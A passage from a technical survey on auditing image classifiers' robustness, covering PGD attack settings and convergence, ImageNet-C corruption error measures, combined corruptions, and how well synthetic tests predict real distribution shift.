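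**Step size.** The step size times the number of steps must be at least the budget, ε. From a random start, a feature may have to move from one edge of the budget to the other, a distance of 2ε. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten steps of 0.01 on a network-intrusion detector, with budgets of up to 0.3. Those steps can move a feature by at most 0.1, and PGD was weaker than FGSM. Accuracy averaged over the budgets was 76.1% under PGD and 71.3% under FGSM. With steps of 0.05, which can reach the edge of every budget, PGD lowered average accuracy to 67.9%.

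Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the anomaly to the projection cutting steps short at small budgets, and say it is specific to normalised tabular data. But their explanation relies on ten steps of 0.01 adding up to 0.3, when they add up to 0.1. The correct sum explains the result without the projection, and the same mistake would weaken PGD on images too. Their proposed step size, ε divided by the number of steps, is barely large enough, because a feature that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if its gradient never changes sign.

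Very long steps have the opposite problem and make the attack bounce, as it did in the worked example. Durgule's experiments, described below, use a step size of a quarter of the budget, and Huang and colleagues use both a quarter and a tenth. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that a fixed step size doesn't guarantee convergence, which is why Auto-PGD, a later variant, shortens its steps as it runs.

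**Restarts.** Different random starts can lead to different local maxima of the loss, points from which no small move raises it further. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a method that discourages large output scores. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the usual attack with 40 steps of 0.01 and one start, 39.0% with 200 steps of about 0.2, and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts of that second attack. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a high loss. Under the same three attacks, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell much less, from 95.2% to 92.7% and then 88.0%.

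The restarts have to be combined image by image. Suppose two runs each leave accuracy at 60%. If they fool the model on the same images, the combined accuracy is 60%, but if they fool it on entirely different images, it is 20%. Averaging the two runs would give 60% either way. Huang and colleagues also include the result of the single-step attack, FGSM, for each image, so the accuracy they report under PGD can never be higher than under FGSM.

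**Loss function.** Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but it is only a proxy for whether the label is wrong. In a ten-class problem, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, because the true label's probability is then below 0.1 and some other label's must be higher. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, and between the two values the label can be either. The alternative is to attack the margin directly, as in the worked example. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a margin loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy, leaving accuracy at 94.0% instead of 93.2% after 40 steps. A targeted attack was slightly stronger, at 92.7%. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks, since lowering the score of the right class is not quite the same as raising the score of a particular wrong one.

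*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between defences, so an auditor can't rely on settings copied from a paper about a different model.

### Checking that the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more computation no longer lowers the model's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps until doing so no longer makes the attack succeed more often. They also suggest plotting success against the number of steps for at least a few images, and adding steps until the curve is flat. The loss on a single image should rise on most steps. If it keeps jumping up and down, a smaller step size may help.

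"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" states that, for a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks should converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255. In one case, researchers needed a million steps. According to the paper, there is little reason to stop at 100 steps for the sake of realism, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

The number of restarts needs the same doubling test, even when adding steps no longer lowers accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network that scored 57.4% under the paper's standard attack and 57.2% under 100 steps without restarts. By the doubling test, the attack had converged. But when Marius Mosbach ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 test images, where chance can shift the result by a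 point or two, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starts have worked well in earlier research, but 10 would have been far too few for the logit-squeezing network.

By this standard, the attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had not converged. With 20 restarts, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 still lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. With 100 steps, increasing the number of restarts from one to 20 lowered it by 2.5 points. The lowest accuracy in the table is 89.3%, but nothing there suggests that accuracy had stopped falling.

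Even 200 steps can miss adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues took images that had survived 200 steps on five encoders and attacked them with 500. On some of these images, a single step had done much less damage than the gradient predicted and PGD had then done much more, which suggests a strongly curved loss. The longer attack succeeded on 79 of 283 such images. It succeeded on none of the 478 images where the single step had done roughly what the gradient predicted and PGD had added little. Four robust encoders had lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, but the perturbation budget was small and left them plenty of margin.

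An attack of 100 steps with 20 restarts needs 2,000 gradients per image, or 20 million for a test set of 10,000. An auditor can greatly reduce this number by dropping each image as soon as one run fools the model. Most of the computation then goes to the images on which no run has yet succeeded, where the model's robustness is still in doubt.

### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all first-order attacks. If they were right, other first-order attacks would add little to an audit once PGD had converged.

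Their evidence was an experiment with 100,000 random starts. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from every start until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the runs had ended at different points. These points were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them. So there were many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and it made little difference which one an attack found.

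This is good evidence about those ten images and those networks, but similar losses do not always mean the same label. On the MNIST network from the same paper, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the images the attack's success depended on the starting point. On the networks that Mosbach and colleagues examined, by contrast, the final losses for a single image could vary widely, and the high ones could be rare. This was a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

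Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that their experiment could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built networks with such maxima, as hard test cases for verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a network robust. For each chosen input, they picked a random change within the budget and trained the network to give a wrong label there, while using adversarial training to keep its labels correct elsewhere. They then discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 adversarial examples across 26 networks, all missed by PGD-type attacks. Because these examples were planted, the result shows that PGD can miss such points but not how often they occur in ordinary networks.

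*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives some idea of how often PGD misses adversarial examples. For each image, its verifier either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. For one MNIST network with a budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. On a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it found more adversarial examples than PGD did. These networks weren't designed to make PGD fail, so PGD misses some examples in ordinary use as well.

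### How the result depends on the budget

A converged attack still gives a result for only one ε. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One copy was trained ordinarily and the other two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule attacked each copy using 20 steps, each a quarter of the attack budget in size, with three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image.

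| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The model trained at a budget of 0.1 loses 13.0 points of accuracy at that budget and 77.7 points at twice that budget. With a maximum allowed drop of 30 points, it would pass the first test and fail the second. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network behaved similarly. Its accuracy held up to its training budget of 0.3 and fell sharply soon after.

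Durgule also recorded the average loss at every step of the attack, to see whether the shape of the curve indicates how robust a model is. The curves for the two adversarially trained models were almost the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. One would expect this, because the attacks used ε = 0.1, where the models' accuracies are also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule instead compares the curves with the models' accuracies at ε = 0.2, which differ by 60 points, and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The experiment does show that accuracy at a larger budget can't be predicted from a loss curve at a smaller one.

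Durgule found that the step at which the label first becomes wrong separated the models more clearly. The ordinary network usually misclassified an image after the first step, while the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure is closer to accuracy by construction, since images that never fail count as robust. These results come from one small network design and one dataset, and Durgule did not test more steps or a wider range of attacks.

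An auditor can repeat the attack at several values of ε and plot accuracy against them, to avoid depending on a single budget. The curve also helps check the attack. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same flat grey, so accuracy must fall to chance by that point. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which no classifier can achieve against an attack that uses the whole budget.

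## Tests with noise, blur and brightness changes

Noise, blur and brightness changes imitate what a cheap sensor, a moving camera or strong sunlight does to a photograph. An auditor needs no gradients to apply them and can score every model on the same altered images. A full run of ImageNet-C, the standard set of image corruptions, takes 75 forward passes per image, far fewer than a long PGD attack needs.

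### The three operations

Gaussian noise adds a different random number to every colour value:

x' = clip(x + σz)

Each entry of z is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With σ = 0.08, about two thirds of the values change by less than 0.08, and 0.08 is about 2.5 times the common adversarial budget of 8/255.

Noise hides differences smaller than σ between neighbouring pixels, such as the texture of fur. Large shapes remain visible because the random changes mostly cancel over an area. Averaged over 100 pixels, the noise is only a tenth of σ. Clipping strong noise also lowers the contrast. On a black pixel, clipping resets every negative draw to 0 and keeps the positive ones, which raises the average value by 0.4σ. White areas darken by the same amount, so at σ = 0.38 black areas average about 0.15 and white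 areas about 0.85.

Blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it in the same colour channel:

x'(i, j) = Σ K(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

K is the kernel, a small grid of weights that add up to 1, and the sum runs over all its positions (u, v). This operation is a convolution. In Gaussian blur, the weights fall with distance from the centre in proportion to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²), where σ is now a width in pixels. Defocus blur uses a disc of weights, and motion blur averages along a line.

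Blurring a single row of pixels with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a sharp edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, into 0, ¼, ¾, 1. Stripes that alternate between black and white at every pixel become ½ everywhere. No sharpening filter can bring the stripes back, because a plain grey area would have given the same result. Blur therefore removes fine texture but keeps the average colour of each region.

The simplest brightness change adds the same offset β to every colour value and clips the result, x' = clip(x + β). The alternative is to work in HSV, a colour system that describes each pixel by its hue, its saturation and its value, which is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The software adds β to the value only and then converts back. This multiplies all three colours by the same factor, so the hue stays the same. For a leaf-green pixel of (0.30, 0.60, 0.20), the two methods give:

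| β | Offset in pixel space | Offset in the HSV value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.60, 0.90, 0.50) | (0.45, 0.90, 0.30) |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 1.00, 0.70) | (0.50, 1.00, 0.33) |

The pixel-space version washes the green out towards white. The HSV version keeps it green but still loses information once the value reaches 1. A lighter pixel of the same hue, (0.40, 0.80, 0.27), also becomes (0.50, 1.00, 0.33) at β = 0.5, so a leaf vein that differed from the leaf only in brightness would disappear. Clipping causes this loss, which is saturation in the photographer's sense. Without clipping, subtracting the offset would restore the image. Darkening has the same problem at 0, where pixels turn black and lose their hue as well.

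### ImageNet-C and its error measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. Some types also vary within a level. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because that would make a model look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur, for use during development.

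Fog usually hides an object more than a brightness change does, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy and hard tests. The corruption error (CE) divides the model's errors by those of a baseline model, AlexNet, an early image network that misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + … + B₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels of one corruption, and B₁ to B₅ are the baseline's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every level, so it compares how much corruption raises each model's error. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the baseline's clean error.

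| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 200 |
| Baseline's error | 43.5% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |
| Model's increase | | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Baseline's increase | | 16.5 | 26.5 | 36.5 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 177.5 |

The corruption error is 200/395 = 50.6%, and the relative corruption error is 150/177.5 = 84.5%. The model is about twice as good as the baseline by the first measure but only slightly better by the second, because it starts 33.5 points ahead on clean images. Over five levels, that lead accounts for 167.5 of the 195 points between the two totals. The other 27.5 points come from the model losing less accuracy under corruption, an average of 30 points per level compared with the baseline's 35.5.

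The published formula for the relative measure has no brackets to show whether the clean error is subtracted once or at every level. Subtracting it once would give 54.1% here. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show that it is subtracted at every level. They report a relative mCE of 105.0% for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet. Assuming that corruption never lowers AlexNet's error, ResNet-50's errors over the five levels add up to at least 24 points less than AlexNet's on every corruption. That is more than the 19.6-point gap between their clean errors, so a single subtraction would give a ratio below 100% for every corruption.

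ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, but corruption lowers its accuracy by slightly more points than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the apparent progress came from better accuracy on clean images.

This conclusion depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. AlexNet's clean accuracy is 56.5%, so it can lose at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose up to 76.1. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50's losses average 78% of AlexNet's. The baseline in the invented example has the same advantage as AlexNet. Its accuracy at level 5 is only 5%, so it can hardly fall further, whereas the model's accuracy is still 40%.

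Clean accuracy doesn't determine robustness either. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% compared with 23.9%), but it has a lower mCE (73.4%) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8%).

mCE values from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it takes its AlexNet figures from an earlier paper instead of remeasuring them. It also reports the plain average error, which needs no baseline. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an auditor who generates the noise tests slightly different images from one who downloads the files.

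### Measurements from 2026

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six image encoders from two families, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. An encoder turns an image into a list of features called an embedding. The researchers applied nine perturbations at five evenly spaced strengths each, and measured classification accuracy for one encoder from each family. The accuracy drops below are for ImageNet, averaged over the five strengths. Accuracy on clean images was 68.4% for CLIP and 86.6% for DINOv2.

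| Perturbation | Range of strengths | CLIP's drop (points) | DINOv2's drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | standard deviation 0.2–1.0 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus blur | disc size 1–5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| JPEG compression | quality 70–30 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | σ 0.02–0.10 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Brightness | HSV value 0.1–0.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The smaller drops for DINOv2 don't show that its training method is better, because its encoder is also larger, with 1,136 million parameters to CLIP's 304 million. DINOv2 also had a final layer trained on labelled photographs, while CLIP used no labelled examples and chose the class name whose text embedding was closest to the image's embedding.

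How much accuracy falls also depends on the dataset. On Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 7.0 on ImageNet. For DINOv2 on Food101, the paper's text gives a drop of 3.3 points under frost, but its table shows accuracy falling from 94.1% to 85.0%, a drop of 9.1 points.

Liu and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels. It takes the embeddings of all the altered versions of an image and finds the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. Across the nine perturbations, the average radius correlated with the accuracy drop at 0.89 to 0.94. The test doesn't always identify the worst perturbation. CLIP's radius on ImageNet was largest under defocus blur, but its accuracy fell most under glass blur.

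A classifier for plant diseases showed far larger drops. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd from smartphone photographs. It classified 99.57% of the clean test images correctly. They then tested it, without retraining, on five corruptions at five levels.

| Corruption | Accuracy at milder levels | Accuracy at level 5 |
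|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | above 95% up to level 4 | 67.81% |
| Blur | above 90% up to level 4 | 64.06% |
| Brightening | 90.21% at level 1 | 23.85% |
| Darkening | | 23.21% |
| Noise | 97.11% at level 2, 67.33% at level 3 | 20.16% |

The strongest brightening lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to their training photographs, which they took under controlled lighting against a plain background, so the images included no large changes in exposure. This is plausible, and it would also explain why JPEG compression reduced accuracy so little, since the training images were JPEGs. They did not test the explanation by training a second network on images of varied brightness. They treat the corruptions as a substitute for field photographs, which they had not yet collected.

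Phones and robots often run compressed vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared the small SmolVLM2-500M with the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was stored at four bits per parameter. Erol took 100 images that both models had answered correctly and blurred them with a 5 × 5 kernel and σ = 2. Each model then got 97 right, a drop of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 7).

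Erol also ran the Qwen model at 16-bit precision, found no drop in accuracy, and concluded that four-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. The results don't support this, because both versions got 97 of the blurred images right. They differed only on the clean images, where the 16-bit model also got 97 right and the four-bit model scored 100% because Erol had selected images that it got right. The four-bit model's accuracy could therefore only stay level or fall, while the 16-bit model could gain on some images what it lost on others.

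The blur was also weaker than σ = 2 suggests. A 5 × 5 kernel extends only two pixels in each direction, which cuts off the outer part of the bell curve and reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels. Scoring was lenient, since a caption counted as correct if it shared one content word with the reference caption. The experiment therefore shows that mild blur did little visible damage on easy images, but its results can't be used to rank the models.

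### What a severity level means

A severity level is a label for a setting in the code, and the setting can change with image size. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code with these values of σ for Gaussian noise. The last row gives the five strengths Liu and colleagues used.

| Images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
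| Up to 32 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 64 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| More than 64 pixels wide | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Level 5 noise on a small CIFAR-10 image is therefore weaker than level 2 noise on a large photograph. The strongest noise in Liu and colleagues' test also falls between levels 1 and 2 for large images, which helps explain why CLIP lost only 2.4 points.

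In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with CLIP. They tested three classifiers that pass a CLIP embedding through a layer of named concepts, such as parts of a bird, before choosing a label. On ImageNet, Gaussian noise at level 5 cut their accuracy from 70–76% to 5–9%. The strength of the noise is not the only difference between the two results, because these classifiers also use a smaller CLIP encoder and the extra layer. Still, a reader who saw each result labeled only "CLIP, Gaussian noise" would draw opposite conclusions from them.

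Corruptions at the same severity level also differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues set their severity levels using two measures of image quality, PSNR and SSIM. At level 5, accuracy was 47% to 54% when patches of the image were masked, but only 5% to 9% under noise. The order of difficulty also changed with the dataset. On ImageNet, patch masking was the mildest of ten corruptions for all three classifiers. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the mildest was fog for one classifier and a form of pixel dropout for the other two.

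Matching corruptions by a quality measure such as PSNR does not make them equally hard for a classifier. PSNR depends only on the average squared change to the pixels. Ignoring clipping, noise with σ = 0.1, a brightness offset of 0.1, and painting 4% of a mid-grey image black all give an average squared change of 0.01, and so a PSNR of 20 decibels. Yet the offset may leave every detail visible, while the black patch may cover the bird's head. SSIM compares local patterns instead, but it does not account for which parts of the image matter for classification.

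The strongest level of corruption can remove the object from the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their range as "negligible to pulverizing", and Zhang and colleagues call their level 5 images "visibly destroyed". A wrong answer reveals little about the model if nobody could tell what the corrupted photograph shows. An auditor can check this by asking a few people to label a sample of the level 5 images, and can report results separately for any level where people cannot identify the objects.

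Averaging over the levels can hide a sudden collapse in accuracy. In Mandal and colleagues' test, blur lowered accuracy by an average of only 9.18 points, but the drop was 35.5 points at level 5 and averaged 2.6 points over the other four levels. If the maximum allowed drop were 30 points, the plant classifier would pass on the average but fail at level 5. JPEG compression shows the same pattern, with an average drop of 7.72 points and a drop of 31.8 points at level 5.

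The choice of summary can also change which corruption looks worst. Brightening causes the largest average drop in accuracy, 43.18 points, because it already lowers accuracy at level 1, but accuracy at level 5 is lowest with noise.

A plain average also treats the five levels as equally common. If 1% of a farmer's photographs had level 5 blur and the rest were spread evenly over the milder levels, the expected drop would be about 3 points. For a phone with a damaged lens that always blurs at level 5, the drop would be 35.5 points. Publishing the accuracy at every level lets readers weight the levels to match their own use.

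### Combined corruptions

Real photographs often have several faults at once, and a model that handles each one alone may fail when they occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lane detector that works in fog or with motion blur, but fails when both are present. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Three corruptions with five levels each, plus the option of leaving each one out, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests: one clean, 15 with a single corruption, 75 with a pair and 125 with all three. A fourth corruption raises the total to 1,296.

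Testing the corruptions in every possible order raises the number of tests from 216 to 916. Order matters for noise and blur because blurring a noisy image with the two-dimensional version of the ¼, ½, ¼ kernel reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 37.5% of its original value, while noise added after blurring stays at full strength. Blurring first is usually more realistic, since a camera's lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

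TestifAI tests the model on clean data, single corruptions and pairs of corruptions, and estimates its accuracy under combinations of three or more. The simplest estimate multiplies the accuracies under each corruption, on the assumption that corruptions act independently. If a model scores 90% under one corruption, 80% under a second and 70% under a third, the estimate for all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Arif and colleagues suggest checking the assumption with a statistical test of whether the measured accuracies for pairs match the products.

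When clean accuracy is below 100%, the product rule counts the clean errors once for each corruption. Suppose a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and three corruptions have no effect on it, alone or combined. Its accuracy is 90% under each corruption and under all three together, but the rule predicts 72.9% for the combination. Dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy, multiplying the results together, and then multiplying by the clean accuracy once would fix this.

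For their main method, Arif and colleagues train a random forest of 100 trees on the severity levels of the corruptions and whether the model classified each altered image correctly. The forest then predicts the share of images that the model would classify correctly under an untested combination of severity levels.

They compared these predictions with the results of running all 216 tests on five models. The models recognised digits, small photographs, objects on the road and traffic signs, and judged whether two written questions meant the same. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 points of the measured accuracy. This figure overstates how well the method predicts new results, because the forest was trained on the results of the single and paired tests. The 27 tests with all three corruptions at level 3 or above are a better check, because the forest was not trained on any of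 them. For each of the five models, its estimate of the average accuracy over those tests was off by at most 10.9 points.

Skipping the 125 triple tests cuts the number of model runs by 58%, from 2.16 million to about 900,000 for 10,000 images. TestifAI can save more by processing images in batches of 100 and stopping a test once accuracy changes by less than half a percentage point between successive batches. Accuracy on 100 images can only change in whole percentage points, so the test stops when several batches in a row have exactly the same score. Stopping early raised the saving to 83% for the traffic-sign model but only to 61.6% for the model trained on CIFAR-10, and it saved no further runs on the written questions.

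The forest works best when the model's failures already appear in the paired tests. It predicts by averaging accuracies from the single and paired tests, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest of them. If accuracy stays above 60% under every pair of corruptions but falls to 20% under all three, the forest will miss the drop. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that effects that appear only when three or more corruptions are combined can mislead the forest, and they recommend also testing a few of the larger combinations. An auditor who does so should include the combination with every corruption at its strongest.

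Combining alterations also makes an image more likely to become unrecognisable. TestifAI can filter out such combinations with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses another network's features to measure how far a set of altered images has moved from the originals. On the road scenes, Arif and colleagues judged by eye that images with a KID of up to about 0.06 were still valid. They compared two combinations whose severity levels each added up to 10. One had a KID of 0.044 and was probably valid, while the other had a KID of 0.088 and probably was not, so the sum of the levels is a poor guide to validity. KID is unreliable for single images, since Arif and colleagues found recognisable and unrecognisable CIFAR-10 images with equal scores.

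## Whether synthetic tests predict performance under real shift

The developers of the plant-disease classifier in the previous section blurred and brightened their test images because they had no photographs from farms yet. Such corruptions are a good substitute for the missing data only if models that perform well on them also perform well under the real shift. The evidence for this is mixed and depends heavily on the kind of shift.

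### Kinds of real shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts come from actual applications. Five of them show how much the datasets vary. The comparison score estimates how well the model would do without the shift.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | new hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
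| Animals in wildlife photographs | new cameras | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Toxic online comments | focus on one demographic group | worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | later years, worst region | accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Code completion | new codebases | accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 is an average over species of a score that penalises both missed animals and false identifications.

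Noise, blur and brightness changes imitate some of the differences in sensor, focus or exposure that a new camera or hospital may introduce. They don't reproduce changes in camera position or background, or differences between places and times, such as buildings that went up after the training images were taken.

Corruptions also don't change class frequencies, but an auditor can often calculate how such a change would affect accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of healthy leaves and 60% of diseased leaves. Its accuracy is 91.5% if a tenth of the leaves are diseased and 77.5% if half are. This calculation assumes that the leaves within each class look the same as before.

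A model may score lower on new data because the data are harder, rather than because of the shift. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where they are densely planted, even for a model trained on those fields. To check for this, Koh and colleagues trained some comparison models partly on data from the test setting and scored them on that setting. The land-use model gained 16.3 points, so difficult images don't fully explain its low score. In a dataset of police stops in New York, by contrast, large differences between racial groups and locations remained even after training on the worst-served groups.

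WILDS left out that dataset and others in which shift reduced performance only slightly, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. The table therefore shows how much real shift can reduce performance, but not how often it does.

### Test sets rebuilt from the same source

Accuracy can fall substantially even when nobody intends a shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original instructions as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources and, for ImageNet, from a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

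Chance can't explain this, because the sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had used to tune models for almost ten years. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

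The most likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of paid workers who agreed that each candidate ImageNet image showed its assigned class. They then made three test sets with average agreement of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Average accuracy on these sets was 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher, respectively, than on the original test set. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

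The original images had an average agreement of 0.71, so the first set should have been the closest match. The match may be worse than it looks, though. With only ten or so workers per image, some poor candidates would have scored high by luck, and raw search results contain more poor candidates than a finished test set. However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new images.

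### Effective robustness

The straight lines create a problem for anyone who compares accuracy drops. A more accurate model usually has a smaller drop, even if nothing was done to make it robust. Taori and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness, the accuracy a model has under shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy under shift, and β is the line fitted to ordinary models. The original fit uses a log-odds transformation, but the simpler ImageNet formula above is close enough for this example with four invented models.

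| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |
| B: larger, ordinary | 82.0% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0 |
| C: A with better training data | 76.0% | 68.0% | 64.2% | +3.8 |
| D: A with adversarial training | 60.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% | +3.6 |

B does best under shift, but only because it is more accurate everywhere. Unlike B, C has positive effective robustness. D also has positive effective robustness and the second-smallest drop in accuracy, but A is still the better choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a treatment causes. For D it is 50.0 − 64.2 = −14.2 points.

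"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, almost every model lay on the line that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the original. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had much more training data, and their effective robustness (accuracy above the line) was only 1.1 to 2.1 points. Extra data didn't always help, as a network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

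Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to this shift. Among the models that had extra data or special training, effective robustness on the rebuilt test set had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Raw accuracies would correlate much more strongly, because models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more accurate on both the synthetic tests and the rebuilt test set. An auditor who ranks models by raw accuracy under corruption may therefore get roughly the right order for real data, but could get that order from clean accuracy alone.

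Results differed on other natural shifts. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in one dataset and 4.9 in another, although their relative robustness was negative. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Synthetic robustness therefore sometimes carries over to natural shifts, but an auditor can't predict when it will from a single average over many corruptions.

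### Accuracy on the line, and off it

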